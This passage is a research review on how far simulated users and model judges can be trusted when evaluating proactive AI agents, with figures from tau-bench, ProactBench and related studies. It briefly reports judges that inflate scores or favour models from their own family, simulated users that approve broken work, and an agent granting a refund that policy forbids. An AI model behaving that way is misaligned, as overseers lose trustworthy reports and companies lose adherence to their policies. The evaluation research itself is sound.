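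But a need graph requires a complete list of needs in advance. Researchers can write one for a factual question with known steps, but not so easily for someone packing a car, who might benefit from any of several suggestions. Even with such a list, people may disagree about which question is best. When two raters judged whether each question pursued something the user hadn't stated, they agreed on 88% of the questions (kappa 0.76). When they chose the better of two questions, they agreed only 68% of the time (kappa 0.24), and each matched the researchers' scoring rule about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

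## Can simulated users and automated judges be trusted?

Simulated users and automated judges can find faults and support rough comparisons between models, but they can't yet show how well a system would work with people. Most results on proactivity depend on both. One model plays the user, and another model or a fixed rule gives the score, so an agreeable user or a lenient judge can make a system look better than it is.

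### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated user in τ-bench, the set of retail and airline service tasks. Each person read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

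Their *User-Sim Index* (USI) measures how closely a simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

The first four compare behaviour. D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information users give and how early, D3 how they express doubt and ask questions, and D4 how they react when things go wrong. Each averages the scores for several features, such as the share of polite messages. If *M* is the figure for simulated users and *H* the figure for people, a feature scores

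100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. This gives GPT-4o a politeness score of about 48 (100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, where 64.3 is the sum of the two percentages). Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, so its score for short messages is about 7.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with people across five levels of task difficulty, with each level weighted by its number of tasks. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the survey's scale.

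| User | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
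| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 models. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four small models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

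A task about returning an air purifier shows the difference. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember its order number. When the agent later asked the person to identify the order, they replied "I am not sure". The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right one and asked for help finding it.

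The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four specialised simulators, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

The index compares averages, so a simulator that is mildly polite to everyone could match a population in which some people are charming and others are rude. D4 relies on word lists and counts frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The human data is imperfect too. All the participants lived in the United States, and somebody pretending to return an air purifier has less reason to get angry than somebody who paid for one. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for quality, and in a check of 51 conversations it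 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good.

*Lost in Simulation* raises the further concern that simulated users may represent some groups better than others. An agent could then appear to work equally well for everyone in simulation but serve some real customers badly.

### How an easy user distorts each test

A simulated user who volunteers every detail hides an agent's failure to ask clarifying questions. Suppose a customer has two bookings and wants to cancel one. If the simulated customer opens with the booking number, an agent that never asks questions will succeed. If a person wrote only "cancel my trip please", the same agent would have to guess which booking to cancel. The component that Shim and colleagues added to their difficult users has a similar effect, because it makes sure the agent eventually receives every fact.

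Other simulators err in the opposite direction. They reveal a detail only when the agent asks for it, but they always know the answer. In Pu and colleagues' tests of agents on long tasks, for example, the simulated user had the full original instructions. Real customers sometimes don't know the answer, so such tests probably overstate the value of asking questions. A model trained with users who always answer fully may also ask people things they don't know.

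In steering tests, a simulated user who follows willingly makes any route to the goal look good. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another supplied only prompts for making them in a different program. The user called both results "perfect". Testing an assistant on this user would not show whether it steers well. The autobiography interviewer GuideLLM may have benefited from the same weakness, since its advantage in comfort disappeared with real people.

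Simulated opponents are less likely to distort bargaining results when a program sets their prices, as in TERMS-Bench, because they can't give in just to be agreeable.

### Judges that are too kind

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 answer the survey that people had filled in about their conversations, and compared the two sets of ratings. One question asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 steps higher than people's on this two-step scale, or 55% of the scale. It also rated the agent's overall performance too high, by 18% of the scale, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

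A judge that inflates every model's score equally will still rank the models correctly, but its absolute scores mean little. This matters for *ProactiveEval*, where GPT-4o gave most models between 8 and 9 out of 10 for guiding a user, based partly on how naturally the models wrote.

A fixed rule doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it may measure something people don't care about. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's rule marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. They also rated efficiency, smoothness and overall quality almost the same for both groups of conversations.

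However, the customer isn't always the better judge. If an agent grants a refund that company policy forbids, the customer will probably report a success, and the rule will correctly record a failure. Some τ-bench tasks also have faulty answers. The low agreement shows that an agent's τ-bench score is a poor indicator of customer satisfaction, but it doesn't show how often the rule is wrong.

#### Changing the judge

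A judge may also favour models from its own family. In ProactBench, GPT-5.5's lead on help after the task shrank by more than two thirds when Harfi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 as judge with Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 still came first with all three judges, so its rank looks more reliable than the size of its lead. The judges agreed only moderately on individual replies, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.46. Changing the judge may also not have removed all favouritism, because the other two judges applied scoring criteria that GPT-5.4 had written.

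Human ratings give some support to the original judge, GPT-5.4. For 45 replies with at least three human ratings, the majority verdict matched the judge's 64% of the time, and one was "pass" and the other "fail" in only three cases. Agreement was highest on help after the task (kappa 0.79) and lowest on needs implied early in the conversation (0.40). The researchers excluded one rater for agreeing too little with the judge. They had set this rule in advance, but it still raises the measured agreement slightly.

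### Replaying a fixed conversation

ProactBench's fixed histories, recorded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the comparison fair in one sense, since no model gets an easier user by luck.

The drawback of a fixed history is that a more proactive model would have changed the conversation. In the art installation example, such a model might have offered the packing list several turns earlier, leaving nothing to test in the final turn. Instead, it has to continue from Gemini's incomplete replies and gets no credit for the help it would have given sooner. The design also can't show whether the user would have welcomed the list or found it annoying. The 2023 haggling test, in which ChatGPT wrote one line of somebody else's negotiation, had the same limitation.

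Harfi and colleagues tested how much the choice of history matters by regenerating the conversations for 20 of their scenario plans with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. The models' new overall ranking correlated with the original at 0.80, so their order is fairly stable, though the original Gemini histories seemed slightly harder. But the new histories were also fixed, so the test can't show how well any model would have done if it had led the conversation itself.

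The alternative is a simulated user who reacts to the new model. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues base theirs on records of real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as websites and games. The simulated user must keep the original person's goal, requirements and manner while responding to whatever the new agent produces.

It is hard to define what counts as keeping the goal, though. One real user wanted a YouTube channel on any promising topic and settled on alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries, and the researchers' judge rated this a major departure from the goal. But the real user had picked alternate history after the first agent proposed it, and another agent might never have mentioned it. An agent that takes more initiative has more influence on what the user ends up wanting, which makes the original conversation a weaker standard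 for judging the simulated user.

### Building more realistic users

Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the simulator's USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

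*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the handwritten prompt for simulated users with an automated search. For each task, a program writes a set of user personalities, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who is wary of sharing personal details. These simulated users then talk to an agent, and the search scores the program on how human their behaviour looks and how well they cover the variety among real people. A language model edits the program, and the search keeps the best versions. Successful programs moved from describing vague traits to describing specific habits, such as answering only one question at a time.

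On retail tasks, the average of D1 to D4 rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. In a blind test with 87 conversations, raters judged the improved simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary simulated users and 80.0% for actual humans. The gain was smaller for everyday chatbot conversations, where the average rose from 37.3 to 49.7. The search also optimised features much like those in the index, so part of the gain in the index score is to be expected. For the service tasks, the search needed the 495 human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, so a company without such records couldn't copy the method directly.

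The more important test is whether training with realistic simulated users produces better agents. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with ordinary simulated users and another on a mixture that included the new, realistic ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. The 23% gain that the paper reports is the relative increase. If each agent had about half the chats, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance, although comparing the agents within each task favoured the second more strongly. The participants also weren't entirely free in what they said, because a language model suggested replies and gave them the facts of the task bit by bit. Many of the new simulated users also revealed facts gradually.

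*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with more realistic simulators did better on WildBench, a set of requests from real conversations with chatbots.

#### Copying real people's habits

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) bases its simulated users on people in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o turned the person's habits into a profile of up to 15 instructions, with examples from their messages where possible. One student had written "can u list three things that the government does". Without a profile, the simulator began "Hi there! I'm looking to understand more about the roles of government", but with one it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does".

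A judge model compared simulated and real conversations on five aspects, and the share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge, one of the five, already matched 93% of the time. For the other four, which concern how people communicate, the average rose from about 7% to only 33%.

On τ-bench, adding these profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The change varied widely across the six models that played the user, from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. No people attempted the tasks with the same agent, so we can't tell whether the new scores are closer to its success rate with real users. The profiles also describe people chatting with a general assistant, and the same people might write differently to an airline.

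The study warns that models given a handwritten personality, like that of an angry or upset customer, can exaggerate wildly and even add stage directions such as "*sniffling*". τ-bench's tasks include notes on personality. Removing them raised the agent's retail success rate from 60.5% to 77.2% when GPT-4o played the customer, but only from 75.4% to 77.2% when GPT-5 did. A drop in success with "difficult users" may therefore reflect the model playing them as much as the agent.

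#### Checking a simulator without people

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach, with simulated users that can click through a website as well as chat. The toolkit measures how many of the agent's functions these users exercise and how many distinct failures they expose, which makes it useful for finding faults before a product launches. Its test of realism is weaker. A judge model checks whether each message fits the user's assigned profile, goal and knowledge, but never compares it with what real people write. A simulated customer who is far too patient could pass easily, provided the profile doesn't rule that out.

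Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such checks by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as changing their goal, making them favour one agent or telling them to approve broken work. VISTA's measures caught five of the ten, but even the most favourable of them scored a group of users who approved broken work above a normal group in 99% of comparisons. The behavioural part of the USI caught none, though it was built for customer service, and a comparison of averages can't reveal that one user is pursuing the wrong goal. The team's own measures caught all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same researchers had chosen the faults. When their best measure was set to let through only 5% of the conversations with individual faults, it also rejected 90% of the sound simulated conversations.

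It is becoming easier to make simulated users sound human. In *PersonaForge* (2026), raters trying to tell simulated users from real ones were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a convincing simulated user isn't necessarily useful for comparing agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the results with the ranking from real users. The simulator that came closest put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, but it was only fourth at reproducing real users' overall patterns of behaviour. The simulator that best reproduced those patterns got 26 pairs right.

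A simulated user can write unlike real users and still judge search results much as people do. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people, but its relevance judgements produced almost the same ranking of search systems as those of official human assessors.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers would report whether the agents ranked the same with people as with simulators. To test proactivity, the smaller set would also need some conversations in which people can ignore a question, refuse a suggestion or leave.
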